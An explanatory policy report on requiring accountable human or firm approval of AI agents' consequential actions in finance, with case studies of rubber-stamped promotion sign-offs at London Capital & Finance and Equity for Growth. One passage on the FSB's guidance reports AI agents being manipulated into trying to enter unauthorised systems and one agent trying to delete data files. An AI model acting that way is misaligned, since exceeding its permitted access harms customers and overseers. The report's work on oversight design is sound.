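# Requiring an accountable person or firm to approve what AI agents do in regulated work

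## What approval by an accountable person or firm means for AI agents

Under prior approval, the law forbids a risky act until a particular person or a licensed firm has agreed to it, and whoever agreed is accountable if it goes wrong. For instance, a UK company without a financial licence may not advertise an investment until a licensed firm has approved the advertisement. Regulators have begun to ask where to require prior approval for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out steps themselves, such as sending a payment or filing a claim, rather than only giving advice.

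A 58-year-old woman has a guaranteed pension from a former employer, with a transfer value of £300,000, and tells an AI agent to move it to an online investment platform. In an afternoon, the agent can request the valuation, open the new account, and fill in and submit the forms. Once the old scheme has paid out the money, she has given up a guaranteed income for life and cannot rejoin the scheme. Who must approve the transfer before the old scheme pays out?

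The pension saver must consent to the transfer, but she is the person the rules protect, so her consent cannot be the only safeguard. Where her guaranteed benefits are worth more than £30,000, UK law also requires her to take advice first from an adviser licensed by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the conduct regulator. The trustees of her old scheme must confirm that she took the advice, and they can block a transfer that shows certain signs of a scam. Neither the adviser nor the trustees quite approve the transfer. The adviser answers for the advice, but she can go ahead even if the adviser recommends against it. The trustees do not judge whether the transfer suits her.

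From here on, "approver" means the person or firm whose consent the law requires before an act and who is liable for giving it. Much of what regulators call human oversight of AI includes either the power to withhold consent or the liability, but not both.

A consequential action changes someone's money, health, rights or legal position and is difficult or impossible to undo. The pension transfer is an example, unlike a reminder email. A regulated domain is work that the law reserves for licensed people or firms, such as finance, medicine and law. Sign-off is an approver's recorded approval. It proves that the approver consented, and when, but not that they checked the action first, as they should, or even read what they were approving.

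### Where the approval can sit

The simplest design is approval of each action. The agent prepares a transfer, for example, then waits until someone with authority approves it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, described this as "human-in-the-loop" oversight in its June 2026 consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Its example was the approval of a health insurance claim, where accuracy may matter more than speed. The approver sees the actual customer and the actual sum, but reviewing every case is slow. At twenty minutes a case, one reviewer gets through 24 transfers in an eight-hour day, and a busy agent could prepare 25 before the reviewer had finished the first. Either the agent has to wait or the reviewer has to spend less time on each transfer.

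Under class approval, the approver agrees in advance to a type of action within stated limits, such as transfers of under £10,000, between pensions that carry no guarantees, to platforms on a fixed list. Anything outside the limits goes to a person. US brokers already do something similar with automated trading, where they must set limits before orders reach the market. Judging a rule takes a different skill from judging a case, and a badly drawn limit goes on harming customers until somebody notices the pattern, whereas a bad decision about one transfer harms one customer. The FSB's draft has a rough counterpart for highly autonomous systems such as agents, called "human-in-command", in which people decide how much autonomy a system gets and set its guardrails.

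Under licensing, the state approves an actor rather than each act, as it does with drivers and doctors. For AI agents, the licence could go to the operator, meaning the company that runs the agent, or to the approver, so that only firms with proven competence could consent to what agents do. Licensing the operator doesn't add a second check on individual decisions, such as one about a pension, but it gives the regulator a licence it can revoke.

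A legislator could combine these forms of approval, for example by having a licensed approver set the limits for routine transfers and review large ones individually. That combination is probably the one to consider seriously for agents that act thousands of times a day.

### A person's name or a firm's licence

An approver can be a human being or a company, and the two have different things to lose.

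A named person who approves an agent's work puts their career at risk. Depending on the domain, a regulator or professional body can fine them, ban them from the industry or strike them off a register. This personal risk gives them a reason to be careful that a corporate fine may not. But few individuals could afford to replace a lost £300,000 pension, let alone a few hundred of them if an agent repeated the same mistake.

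A firm risks its licence and capital, and it can compensate people, usually with insurance behind it. Insurers also have their own reasons to ask about the firm's checks before covering it. But shareholders and insurers bear the cost of a failure, and the employee who clicked "approve" may have left by the time anyone adds up the losses. A small firm with little capital may provide neither personal accountability nor compensation, since it can close and leave the customer with no one to claim against.

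Holding a person liable is a better way to make the approver attentive, while holding a firm liable is a better way to get redress for people who are harmed. Laws differ on which of the two must give approval. US brokerage industry rules require a registered principal, an individual with a supervisory qualification, to approve most retail advertising before a broker uses it. The UK rule on investment advertising gives the duty to approve to a firm.

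### Section 21: one business approves what another wants to do

That UK rule is section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which has been in force for a quarter of a century. It applies to financial promotions, which are invitations or inducements to engage in investment activity, communicated in the course of business. Newspaper adverts, websites and social media posts can all be financial promotions.

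In its simplest form, the rule described in the FCA's *Approving financial promotions* is that a person must not communicate a financial promotion unless that person is an authorised firm (one licensed by the FCA or its sister regulator for banks and insurers), an authorised firm has approved the promotion, or an exemption applies. Breaking the rule is a criminal offence punishable by up to two years in prison, and an investor who bought because of an unlawful promotion can often get the money back.

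The firm that approves a promotion is called a section 21 approver. Before approving it, the firm must confirm that it complies with the FCA's rules, including that it be fair, clear and not misleading. The FCA also gives approvers guidance on having the right expertise and on monitoring promotions after approval, because a true statement about an investment can become false. Since 7 February 2024, most approvers have needed a separate FCA permission to approve promotions.

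An AI agent is in a similar position to an unauthorised property developer that wants to sell bonds to the public. The developer has no FCA licence to lose and has passed no test of competence, so section 21 requires it to get approval from an accountable firm that has a licence and has passed such a test. The agent's position is more extreme because nobody can fine it, ban it or send it to prison. If anyone is to answer for what it does, that has to be a person or company behind it.

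How well the comparison fits depends on who runs the agent. A bank that runs one already has a licence and answers for its systems, and a section 21 arrangement would add a second firm to check the first. The closer match is a technology company with no financial licence whose agent acts for customers across other firms' services. The FCA is aware of this possibility. Its Mills Review (2026), a study of AI's long-term effect on retail finance, describes AI turning from a back-office tool into a more autonomous part of how regulated services are delivered. According to *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, that shift raises questions of authorisation, accountability and financial promotions, particularly where agents act on behalf of firms or consumers.

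An approver can check a financial promotion more thoroughly than an agent's actions. A promotion is a fixed text, so the approver can read all of it, ask for evidence behind each claim, send it back, and take three weeks over it, and the public sees the same version the approver read. An agent produces a stream of actions, each of which depends on what happened a moment earlier. The approver of a pension transfer sees a form and perhaps the agent's own account of why the transfer makes sense, which is a bit like approving an advert from the advertiser's description of it. A promotion also moves no money until someone reads it and decides to invest, which leaves time for second thoughts, whereas the agent's action moves the money directly.

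This limit already appears in the FCA's rulebook. A firm may not approve a promotion that an unauthorised business will make in a personal visit, a telephone call or other interactive dialogue. There is no finished text to approve. An AI agent that talks a customer into an investment, composing each sentence as it goes, looks much more like a telephone call than a brochure. Extending section 21 to agents would therefore require something fixed for the approver to examine, such as a single proposed transaction or a written set of limits.

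### What the rules already ask of firms whose agents act

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory body that oversees the US brokerage industry. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) briefly discusses AI agents, which it defines as systems that can autonomously perform and complete tasks on behalf of a user. The first risk it lists is agents acting "without human validation and approval". The second is agents exceeding the scope and authority that the user intended.

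FINRA says firms "may wish to consider" where to put a human in the loop, how to track what AI agents do, and how to restrict their behaviour, but it names no action that a person must approve first. The binding requirement is Rule 3110, an older rule that is not specific to AI and obliges every broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. If a broker's agent sold the wrong shares, the broker would have to defend that system, but letting the agent sell without approval would not in itself have broken any rule. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reported on a post in which Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, invited firms to describe their approach to agents. FINRA was still gathering views at that point.

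The FSB has gone further towards prior approval, though without legal force. Its June draft suggested that institutions define which agent actions need human approval, such as high-risk actions and steps outside the scope that people first set for the agent. For agents that handle customers' money, it listed human approval, or dual authorisation by two people, for transactions above a certain value. It also suggested keeping agents away from direct access to payment systems, so that a human has to execute the payment. That last measure may be the most useful, because an agent without access to the payment system cannot pay even if it fails to follow an instruction to ask first. Turner (2026), in *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services*, reports from the FSB's final text that a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised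 systems, and that one agent tried to delete data files.

The FSB also addressed what it called rubber-stamping, where reviewers consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing anything. Its draft told institutions to look for such reviewers and to reward staff for the quality of their oversight decisions. It also wanted the people who monitor a system after launch to be different from those who built it. However, all of these people work for the institution that benefits from the agent's speed.

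The final version came out on 15 October 2026. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB now says that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval. It also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" because, in its words, agents "do not reason like humans", and they may pursue a goal in unexpected ways. A manager who approves an employee's work relies on shared common sense about what the employee would never do, and the FSB is warning firms not to assume that software has the same common sense. Turner notes that all 12 of the FSB's practices remain voluntary.

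The *Response to Consultation* from Certavixx Technologies, a company with an interest in selling assurance for AI systems, argues that "human oversight" can mean approval before an action, monitoring with the ability to intervene, or general governance of a system. Nobody can implement or examine the control, it argues, until someone specifies which. It also argues that controls should depend on what a system has the authority to do, whatever the vendor calls it. The same model might draft research notes, recommend loans to a human underwriter or execute payments, and only some of those uses need prior approval. Both points seem right, and the second is why this report ties approval to consequential actions. A rule that applied to "AI agents" would give firms a reason to relabel their agents as workflow tools.

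The UK instead holds senior managers responsible. Under the senior managers regime, a financial firm needs the regulator's approval before it appoints someone to certain senior roles, and it must record what each of those people is responsible for. If the firm then breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. Although the regulator must approve the manager, nobody has to approve what an AI agent does. The manager is held responsible afterwards, more for the state of the firm's controls than for a particular transfer the agent made.

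The FCA intends to rely on this. Ropes & Gray report that the FCA has consistently said it will not write AI-specific rules and expects firms to manage AI under existing ones, including the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty, a general obligation to seek good outcomes for retail customers. The Mills Review found the framework sound overall, according to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. The House of Commons Treasury Committee was less comfortable with the regulators' approach, which it called "wait-and-see" in January 2026. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of accountability the FCA expects.

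In October 2026 the FCA issued *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice from its supervisory work and its testing programmes for firms. The examples help firms apply existing rules, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explained in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), so they create no new duty to obtain approval. But lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expected supervision and enforcement to follow from failings that the FCA had detected at more than 200 companies. It is less clear what a senior manager should do to stay safe. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

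Meanwhile, the FCA proposes to loosen the regime's existing prior check by letting firms notify it of appointments to some senior roles instead of waiting for its approval. Lawyers warned in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* that unsuitable people could get through. The change would leave some UK firms' AI agents under managers whom only the firm had vetted.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general statutory duty of human oversight. Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use, which includes being able to disregard or reverse an output or stop the system. The firm that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training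 and authority to do it. These people can intervene, but the Act does not generally require a system to wait for a person's approval before it acts. The high-risk list does not include moving a pension on the owner's instructions.

Article 14 does contain one rule that requires approval before action. When a remote biometric system, such as face recognition on a camera feed, identifies someone, the user may not act on the match until at least two competent people, who can work for the same organisation, have separately verified and confirmed it. Policing, migration and border control are exempt where the law considers the requirement disproportionate. The rule is narrow, but it resembles an approval requirement because it bans acting on a defined output until a stated number of people agree.

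These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has deferred them, as Certavixx Technologies notes. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand that a human intervene after the decision, and can contest the outcome. A firm can avoid the restriction by having a person make the decision, but that person's involvement has to be real. In a 2023 case about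 the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision where the lender drew strongly on it.

The UK has relaxed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets firms fully automate most significant decisions if they tell the person, let them make their case, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Neither version fits the pension transfer very well, because both cover decisions a firm makes about a person, while the agent in the example is following its user's instructions.

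None of these rules requires an outside firm to approve an agent's action. The closest requirement in the AI Act is that an independent body must assess some biometric systems before they go on sale, but that is approval of a product rather than an action. Otherwise, the reviewer belongs to the firm that runs the agent, or the regulator gets involved later. If a licensed platform ran the agent in the pension example, the only outsiders with a say would be the adviser and the old scheme's trustees, whose roles come from pensions law that Parliament wrote without considering AI.

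## The director who signed off London Capital & Finance's bond promotions

Floris Huisamen was the risk and compliance director at London Capital & Finance (LCF), which sold minibonds to the public. A minibond is a high-risk loan from an individual to a company, and the lender usually cannot sell it or get out early. Huisamen's job included confirming that LCF's advertising met the FCA's rules. He worked for the company whose claims he was checking, as most people who review AI agents would under the rules described above.

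LCF sold over 16,700 minibonds to 11,625 people, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Huisamen. Most of the bonds paid between 6.5% and 9% a year, and LCF told investors it would lend their money to carefully chosen small businesses. More than a third of the investors had first visited comparison websites that looked independent, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2023) on LCF. LCF paid for those websites, which listed its bonds above bank accounts paying around 2%.

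The company went into administration in January 2019, owing bondholders £237.8 million, or about £20,000 each. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO charges eight over London Capital & Finance collapse* (2026) later estimated the loss at £251 million. According to A&O Shearman's *UK High Court Finds London Capital & Finance Plc* (2024), the High Court found in a civil case in November 2024 that LCF had been a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. The FCA's case against Huisamen was that he recklessly signed off promotions when he knew of clear risks that they broke the rules. It made no finding on whether he had committed a crime.

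### From an outside approver to the company's own director

Until June 2016 LCF was not an authorised firm, so section 21 required it to get outside approval for its promotions. Sentient Capital London gave that approval. But between October 2015 and January 2016 Huisamen had designed the process Sentient used, and in February 2016 LCF formally engaged him to provide compliance services.

In September 2016 the FCA wrote to Sentient Capital about misleading statements on LCF's website, and Sentient Capital's chief executive and compliance officer signed the reply. Gloster (2020), in *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation*, found that FCA staff did not notice that this compliance officer was also LCF's. Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a former Court of Appeal judge, led the inquiry that the Treasury ordered into the FCA's handling of LCF.

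On 7 June 2016 the FCA authorised LCF as a credit broker, which allowed LCF to issue its own promotions, including those for its bonds, without an outside approver. The licence had nothing to do with bonds, and LCF wasn't doing the work it covered. LCF told the FCA that its revenue from regulated business in 2015 and 2016 was £0. Even now, an authorised firm needs no approver permission for its own promotions. LCF also displayed its authorised status prominently in its advertising, which reassured investors about bonds that the FCA did not regulate.

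Huisamen, who had joined the board in July 2016, then ran the same process inside the company. It is hard to say how much protection investors lost when the outside approver left, because the approver's process had come from Huisamen.

### The three-step process and what he skipped

At its fullest, the process had three steps. Huisamen first filled in a verification schedule, a table that listed every statement in the promotion, with a column for the supporting evidence. He and LCF's senior management then signed the schedule. Next, he ticked off a checklist of the FCA's promotion rules. Finally, he signed a declaration that the promotion was fair, clear and not misleading.

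The FCA listed 23 items that he handled between February 2017 and November 2018, with the date of each step. Nine were information memoranda, the long documents that are supposed to give an investor all the relevant facts. The rest were brochures and versions of the website. These are the steps that he completed himself:

| Type of promotion | Items | Verification schedule | Rules checklist | Declaration | All three |
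|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information memoranda | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Website versions or pages | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Brochures | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 11 | 11 | 18 | 1 |

Colleagues may have done some of the missing steps, and at least once a colleague signed the declaration. Even so, the director completed the declaration more often than any other step, and it took the least work.

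Huisamen's reason for the gaps was that brochures, emails and some versions of the website did not need the full process, because their wording came from the information memoranda, which had already been through it. But he had taken only one of the nine memoranda through all three steps. He also worked in the wrong order for Series 11, completing the brochure's checklist on 4 June 2018, a day before he verified the memorandum.

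The steps Huisamen skipped probably mattered less than how he carried out the others. He was meant to cite documents in the evidence column, but he relied on senior management's assurances and left the wording unchanged. Management had made the claims it was vouching for, and then signed the schedule alongside him.

In the memoranda, LCF promised, for example, to analyse each borrower's performance over the previous three years. LCF lent to 12 companies, and nine of them were less than a year old when they agreed their loans, including seven that had existed for a few days or weeks. If Huisamen had asked any of the nine for three years of accounts, he would have learned that none existed. The FCA said the process became "a simple and ineffective tick-box exercise".

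### A £1 million loan that paid out £725,000

The FCA explained the most important omission with an example in which LCF raised £1 million from bonds paying 8% a year and lent it to a company for three years. The promotions disclosed that the borrower would pay a 2% set-up fee (£20,000) and that LCF would charge the borrower 10% interest and keep the difference.

They did not disclose that LCF deducted a further 25.5%, or £255,000, to cover marketing and other services. Much of this went on sales. Nazir reports in *London Capital & Finance operated as Ponzi scheme, High Court rules* that a sales agent called Surge Financial received commissions of 25%. After both deductions, the borrower received £725,000.

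It still owed the full £1 million and paid interest on all of it, at £100,000 a year. Over three years it had to pay £1.3 million, using the £725,000 it had received. If it paid the interest annually and the principal at the end, it needed to earn almost 24% a year on the money to break even. If only the disclosed fee had been taken, it would have needed a little under 11%. Some small businesses can reliably earn 11%, but very few can earn 24%. An investor who had read the promotions would not have known that repayment depended on finding those few.

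Under a heading about whether there were any hidden fees, LCF wrote that it would take none "on the interest paid by the Bond". Anyone reading that would conclude that there were no hidden fees. Read very narrowly, the statement might have been true, because the fees came out of the loan rather than the investor's interest, but the FCA's rule is about whether a promotion misleads people.

The verification schedule was badly suited to catching the fee that LCF left out, because it only had rows for statements that were in the promotion. Checking every sentence against evidence is worthwhile, but an approver also has to ask what a reasonable customer would want to know and cannot find, and that question is harder to put on a form.

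The promotions were also wrong about the security for LCF's loans. At least 21 stated that LCF took a charge over a borrower's assets at no more than 75% loan to value, so a £1 million loan should have been backed by assets worth at least £1.33 million. Most borrowers owned virtually nothing that LCF could have sold.

### What he knew while he kept signing

Huisamen knew about the 25.5% before he became a director. He told the FCA in an interview that he considered the costs "exorbitant", and he had wanted LCF to negotiate them down. In September 2016 he wrote in LCF's register of conflicts of interest that the borrowers' boards consisted of "a similar group of people for all companies", who had close relationships with LCF's management. Between November 2016 and February 2018 he repeatedly recorded that nobody oversaw the lending decisions and that LCF had no documented lending policy. Management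 resisted when he asked for the reasoning behind its loans.

He also had doubts about the security. In September 2017 he noted in an email that he had seen no evidence that some of the borrowers owned any assets. In a compliance report in January 2018, and again in February, he wrote that it was unclear whether the borrowers legally owned the assets, that LCF had not physically confirmed that the assets existed, and that several borrowers were using the same assets as security. He did not resolve these doubts, and between March and June 2018 he signed off at least 11 promotions that repeated the 75% claim.

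LCF also sold some of its bonds as investments for an ISA, a UK account in which returns are tax-free. To qualify, a bond had to be transferable, and LCF's were not. Huisamen signed off the first ISA memorandum on 30 November 2017. The next day a third party warned him that two lawyers had strongly advised that the bonds did not qualify. LCF's managers, who had no legal qualifications, disagreed and told the lawyers to stop advising on the point. Huisamen accepted the managers' view. 8,388 people put £108 million into these bonds, many of them by moving money out of genuine ISAs.

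He had verified the second ISA memorandum on the same day in November, but he did not sign its declaration until 1 March 2018. The lawyers' warning and both of his compliance reports came between those dates. Nothing in his process required him to check the memorandum again, even though a verification can go out of date before anyone relies on it.

In about October 2018 he learned by chance that LCF had given all its borrowers a payment holiday. He also read forecasts showing that many borrowers would have no trading revenue for years, and he understood that in the meantime LCF could pay existing investors only with new investors' money. On 12 November he signed the verification schedule for another memorandum. A colleague who did not know about the payment holiday relied on that schedule and signed the declaration the same day.

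Two people signed that memorandum, but there was no real check. The FSB's suggestion of dual authorisation for large payments by AI agents has the same weakness, because the second person may confirm only that the first has signed.

The FCA identified no direct financial benefit to Huisamen from the breaches, and it did not explain why he carried on. He may have felt that writing down his concerns was a way of dealing with them, but his employer ignored them and used his signatures.

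### What the regulator failed to ask

Gloster concluded that the FCA had adequate rules and powers but poor policies for using them. Its financial promotions team dealt with LCF, or with Sentient Capital on LCF's behalf, six times between January 2016 and September 2017. The team never asked for details of LCF's systems for approving promotions. It saw its job as judging whether the wording of a promotion was acceptable on its face, so each time LCF changed the wording, the team closed the case.

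In April 2017 the team found that LCF's website had gone back to an earlier version, which contained the same breaches LCF had fixed the previous September. LCF blamed its technical providers. Three members of the team agreed by email that the matter was not important enough for their weekly report.

That June the team complained about two newspaper adverts within a fortnight. LCF replied to the second complaint on 13 June, promising to amend the advert and start an internal disciplinary procedure. On the same day, Huisamen formally became LCF's head of compliance oversight, a role that needed the FCA's approval. The promotions team does not appear to have told the colleagues handling LCF's applications about the adverts.

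On 18 August 2017 the FCA warned LCF that if there was another breach, it would require a senior person to attest formally that the company had adequate controls for approving promotions. LCF replied that its material went through "a full approval process at all times". Gloster found no sign that anyone at the FCA checked this claim.

The files would have been easy to check. By then Huisamen had handled five of the items on the FCA's later list and had completed all three steps for one, the Series 10 memorandum. All three of its forms are dated 24 August, six days after the FCA's warning. The timing may be a coincidence, but this is the only complete set among the 23.

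The threatened attestation would not have added much, because it was another sign-off from inside the company and some FCA staff doubted they could enforce it. The FCA dropped that policy in early 2018. It had held the power to ban misleading promotions since 2012 and used it for the first time against LCF, on 10 December 2018, after its intelligence team came across adverse information in an external database. Before then, one member of the public had called the FCA about LCF at least 15 times, starting in July 2016 with a warning that it could be a pyramid scheme. The FCA later accepted all nine recommendations that Gloster addressed to it alone.

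### The penalty and how long it took

The FCA fined Huisamen £31,800 and banned him from any role in regulated financial services. He earned about £151,800 from LCF in the 22 months when he was signing off its promotions. The FCA set the fine at 30% of that income for the seriousness of the breach, then reduced it by 30% because he settled early. The fine was about a fifth of that income, or £2.74 for each bondholder. He could pay it in four instalments, the last due in February 2026.

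For someone who works in compliance, the ban is probably the heavier punishment. But the FCA issued it on 13 February 2024, seven years after the first signature in its case and more than five years after the last. An approver deciding whether to sign would have to care a great deal about a distant, uncertain penalty for it to outweigh the immediate prospect of annoying their employer.

Holding the firm liable did not work much better. The FCA publicly censured LCF in October 2023 but did not fine it, because the company was insolvent and a fine would have hurt its creditors. If LCF had been solvent, the FCA would also have required it to pay around £237.2 million in restitution. The Treasury compensated bondholders beyond the normal limits of the industry's compensation scheme, so taxpayers bore some of the cost of the failed approvals.

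The people behind the scheme face much larger sums. In the civil case, the judge found one group of defendants liable for £180 million over fraudulent trading and another for £211 million over dishonestly assisting in the fraud, according to Mishcon de Reya, the law firm acting for LCF's administrators. The Serious Fraud Office charged eight people on 16 November 2026, almost eight years after the company stopped selling bonds. Their first hearing is due on 7 December.

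### Recognising rubber-stamping from the records

An outsider with access to LCF's files, and no expertise in bonds, could have noticed several things:

- Huisamen completed all three steps for only one item in 23.
- The evidence column did not refer to documents that supported the claims.
- Eight items had both a verification schedule and a declaration from him, and for six of them he signed both on the same day. On 5 June 2018 he put five signatures on the forms for four different promotions.
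- Promotions came out of the process with the wording they had gone in with, and the FCA mentions none that he refused to sign.
- The FCA wrote about the misuse of LCF's authorised status five times in a year. He promised a correction each time, and the problem came back.
- His own compliance reports contradicted the promotions he went on to sign.

Some of these are weak evidence. A reviewer might do the work over several weeks and sign everything on the last day, and a low refusal rate may mean the drafts were good. Missing forms are easy to spot, but a firm that expects an inspection can fill in every box. The Series 10 memorandum had a full set of forms and still contained the misleading statement about fees.

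The contradiction between his reports and his signatures is much harder to explain innocently. An inspector could have found it by comparing the January 2018 compliance report with the brochures he approved that March. The lack of documents is nearly as telling, and an inspector can test for it quickly by picking one important claim and asking to see what the approver relied on.

Approvals of an AI agent's actions could leave better records than LCF's paper forms did. Software can log which documents an approver opened, for how long, and how often they changed or refused anything, so an auditor could examine every approval instead of a sample. The log would still need to distinguish evidence, such as a valuation from the old pension scheme, from the agent's summary of it. The summary is no better as evidence than the assurances Huisamen accepted from LCF's management.

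## Firms that approved other companies' promotions: Equity for Growth and rebuildingsociety.com

One response to the failure at London Capital & Finance would be to have a separate firm approve promotions instead of the company's own director. Equity for Growth (Securities), a small corporate finance business licensed since 2008, charged companies without an FCA licence for this service. In July 2026 the FCA censured it for approving minibond documents that did not tell investors how much of their money would go to salespeople.

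Equity for Growth approved 36 promotions between January 2018 and August 2019. This was fewer than two a month, so overload does not explain what went wrong. The FCA's case concerned seven information memoranda for four companies. For three of those companies, Equity for Growth approved a first version and then, two to five months later, a revised version that left out the same facts.

The four companies raised £15.3 million. Some of the sellers were Equity for Growth's appointed representatives, which are businesses that carry on regulated activity under the responsibility of an authorised firm, called their principal. Others were outside introducers, who find investors in return for commission. The top commission rate varied by company, from 15% to 27.5% of the money raised. None of the memoranda gave a figure for the commission or explained that it would come out of investors' money.

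Equity for Growth knew about the commissions. For one of the four companies, which the FCA did not name, it collected the investors' money, deducted each seller's commission and passed on the rest. Investors put in £900,000 and the company received £679,250.

Sellers charged different rates, so nobody could work out the total until all the bonds had sold. The FCA still thought the memoranda should have given the range and explained that the final figure was unknown. That seems right, because an investor does not need an exact number to worry about losing up to a quarter of the money at the start. A fifth company paid its sellers out of its own retained profits, and the FCA did not criticise its memorandum.

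### What the bonds had to earn after commission

Asset Life offered investors 8.75% a year for three years. Its sellers charged 15% of whatever they brought in, and Asset Life paid them from the pool of all investors' money. The FCA gave these rounded figures:

| How investors bought | Bonds sold | Amount invested | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through Equity for Growth's appointed representative | 77 | £896,000 | £134,000 |
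| Through eight other introducers | 21 | £350,000 | £52,000 |
| Directly from Asset Life | 31 | £300,000 | £0 |
| Total | 129 | £1,546,000 | £186,000 |

The commission came to about 12% of the pool, and every investor bore it equally. People who bought directly from Asset Life had not dealt with a salesperson and had no reason to expect a commission, but around £36,000 of their £300,000 went towards the cost of selling bonds to other people.

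After commission, Asset Life had £1.36 million left to invest, but it owed interest on the full £1,546,000, or £135,275 a year, and had to repay the full sum. If it paid the interest annually and the capital after three years, it had to earn about 13.9% a year on the remaining money, before its own running costs. Without the commission, 8.75% would have been enough. When Equity for Growth approved the memorandum, it could not know how many people would buy directly. If nobody had, the required return would have been about 15.4%.

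Commission is harder to earn back on a shorter bond because the company has less time. MIX2 offered 12% for one year, and its most expensive known seller charged 20%. If every investor had come through that seller, the company would have kept £800,000 of each £1 million raised and would have had to turn it into £1.12 million within a year, a gain of 40%. Magna Investments X offered 18% over 18 months, and one seller charged 24.5%. On the same assumption, £755,000 would have had to grow to £1.18 million, a gain of 56%. An approver who had done this arithmetic would have wanted to know what investment could earn that much. The average commissions may have been lower, but the FCA could not calculate them because it does not know what 22 of Magna's introducers charged.

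Asset Life went into administration in July 2019, 17 months after the approval. Magna and MIX2 went into liquidation on the same day in August 2021. The unnamed company is still trading.

### How the approver earned its money

Equity for Growth earned £80,302 from the four companies. Only £17,500 of that was for approving the seven memoranda, an average of £2,500 each. It earned £34,000 as security trustee, holding rights over a borrower's assets on behalf of the bondholders, £16,052 for collecting investors' money, and £12,750 for helping to place bonds with investors.

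More than three-quarters of this income therefore came from work that existed only if the bonds went on sale. An approver can reduce its incentive to approve by charging the same fee for a refusal. Here, that would have secured only the £2,500 fee for each decision, and the larger fees would still have depended on the bonds going on sale.

Equity for Growth had another reason to approve the promotions: it depended for income on the appointed representatives it was supposed to supervise. They paid it a retainer and an hourly rate for compliance services, on top of the £80,302 from the bond companies. The FCA's figures show that the representatives earned around £1.18 million in commission on the four companies' bonds. The bonds would have been much harder to sell with a memorandum warning investors that a quarter of their money could go to sellers, and a representative that lost commission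 might have taken its retainer to another principal.

This doesn't prove that the fees caused the bad approvals. The FCA did not give a motive, and a careless firm could have approved the same seven documents. But nobody involved with these bonds had a reason to reward Equity for Growth for refusing. Its main reason to refuse was the risk of losing its licence or having to compensate investors. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, described below, gives better evidence on whether payment affects a checker's judgement.

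### Who paid when the bonds failed

The FCA opened an investigation in April 2019, and that August the firm agreed to withdraw all its approvals. By then the investors had handed over their money. Many complained to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms and can order a firm to pay compensation. Some complaints were about minibonds that two of the appointed representatives, Amyma and Hunter Jones, had promoted, according to the FCA's *Equity for Growth (Securities) Limited enters liquidation*.

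A principal is liable for the regulated business it lets its representatives do, so these investors could claim against Equity for Growth over how its representatives sold the bonds. An approver with no representatives might have faced far fewer claims over the same documents. A law on AI agents would have to state whether the approver owes compensation directly to the person an agent harms.

In October 2023 Equity for Growth told the FCA that it had set nothing aside for the 46 complaints then open, which it thought had no merit. It said that if it could not overturn the ombudsman's decisions in court, it would claim on its insurance where possible or seek "a realistic payment plan tied to the Firm's net profits". By December 2024 there were 117 complaints, according to the FCA's *Second Supervisory Notice* (2025). The ombudsman had rejected 41 and upheld 36, which were worth £1.22 million.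 The other 40, worth £2.13 million, were still open.

The firm had net assets of £17,225 and about £359,000 of insurance to meet these claims. Together, those would have replaced one £300,000 pension, like the one in the opening example, and a quarter of another. The insurer had already paid some awards, but the firm had no cover for claims about one of its representatives, which was itself in liquidation. The firm's revenue in 2023 was £22,500.

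The firm's rescue plans did not persuade the FCA. It forecast revenue of about £2 million for the first half of 2025 and supplied engagement letters with six prospective clients, four of them signed in the previous six days. It also demanded £1 million to £1.5 million from a former representative to cover future awards, but the representative denied owing anything.

In October 2024 the FCA asked the High Court to wind the firm up, and the court made the order on 25 March 2026. The FCA said in announcing the censure that investors' claims now go to the Financial Services Compensation Scheme. Other financial firms fund the scheme through levies, so firms that had nothing to do with these bonds will pay for any compensation.

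The FCA also worked out what it would have fined the firm. It started with the firm's income from the breach, which came to £96,367 with interest, and took 15% of that, or £14,455, to reflect the seriousness of the breach. This was too little to deter other approvers, so the FCA added £400,000. It then applied a discount for settling early and added the £96,367, which brought the total to £386,467.

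As with London Capital & Finance, it imposed none of this because the firm was insolvent. The Official Receiver, the public official in charge of the liquidation, agreed to the settlement. The notice came more than eight years after the first of the seven approvals and penalises no individual.

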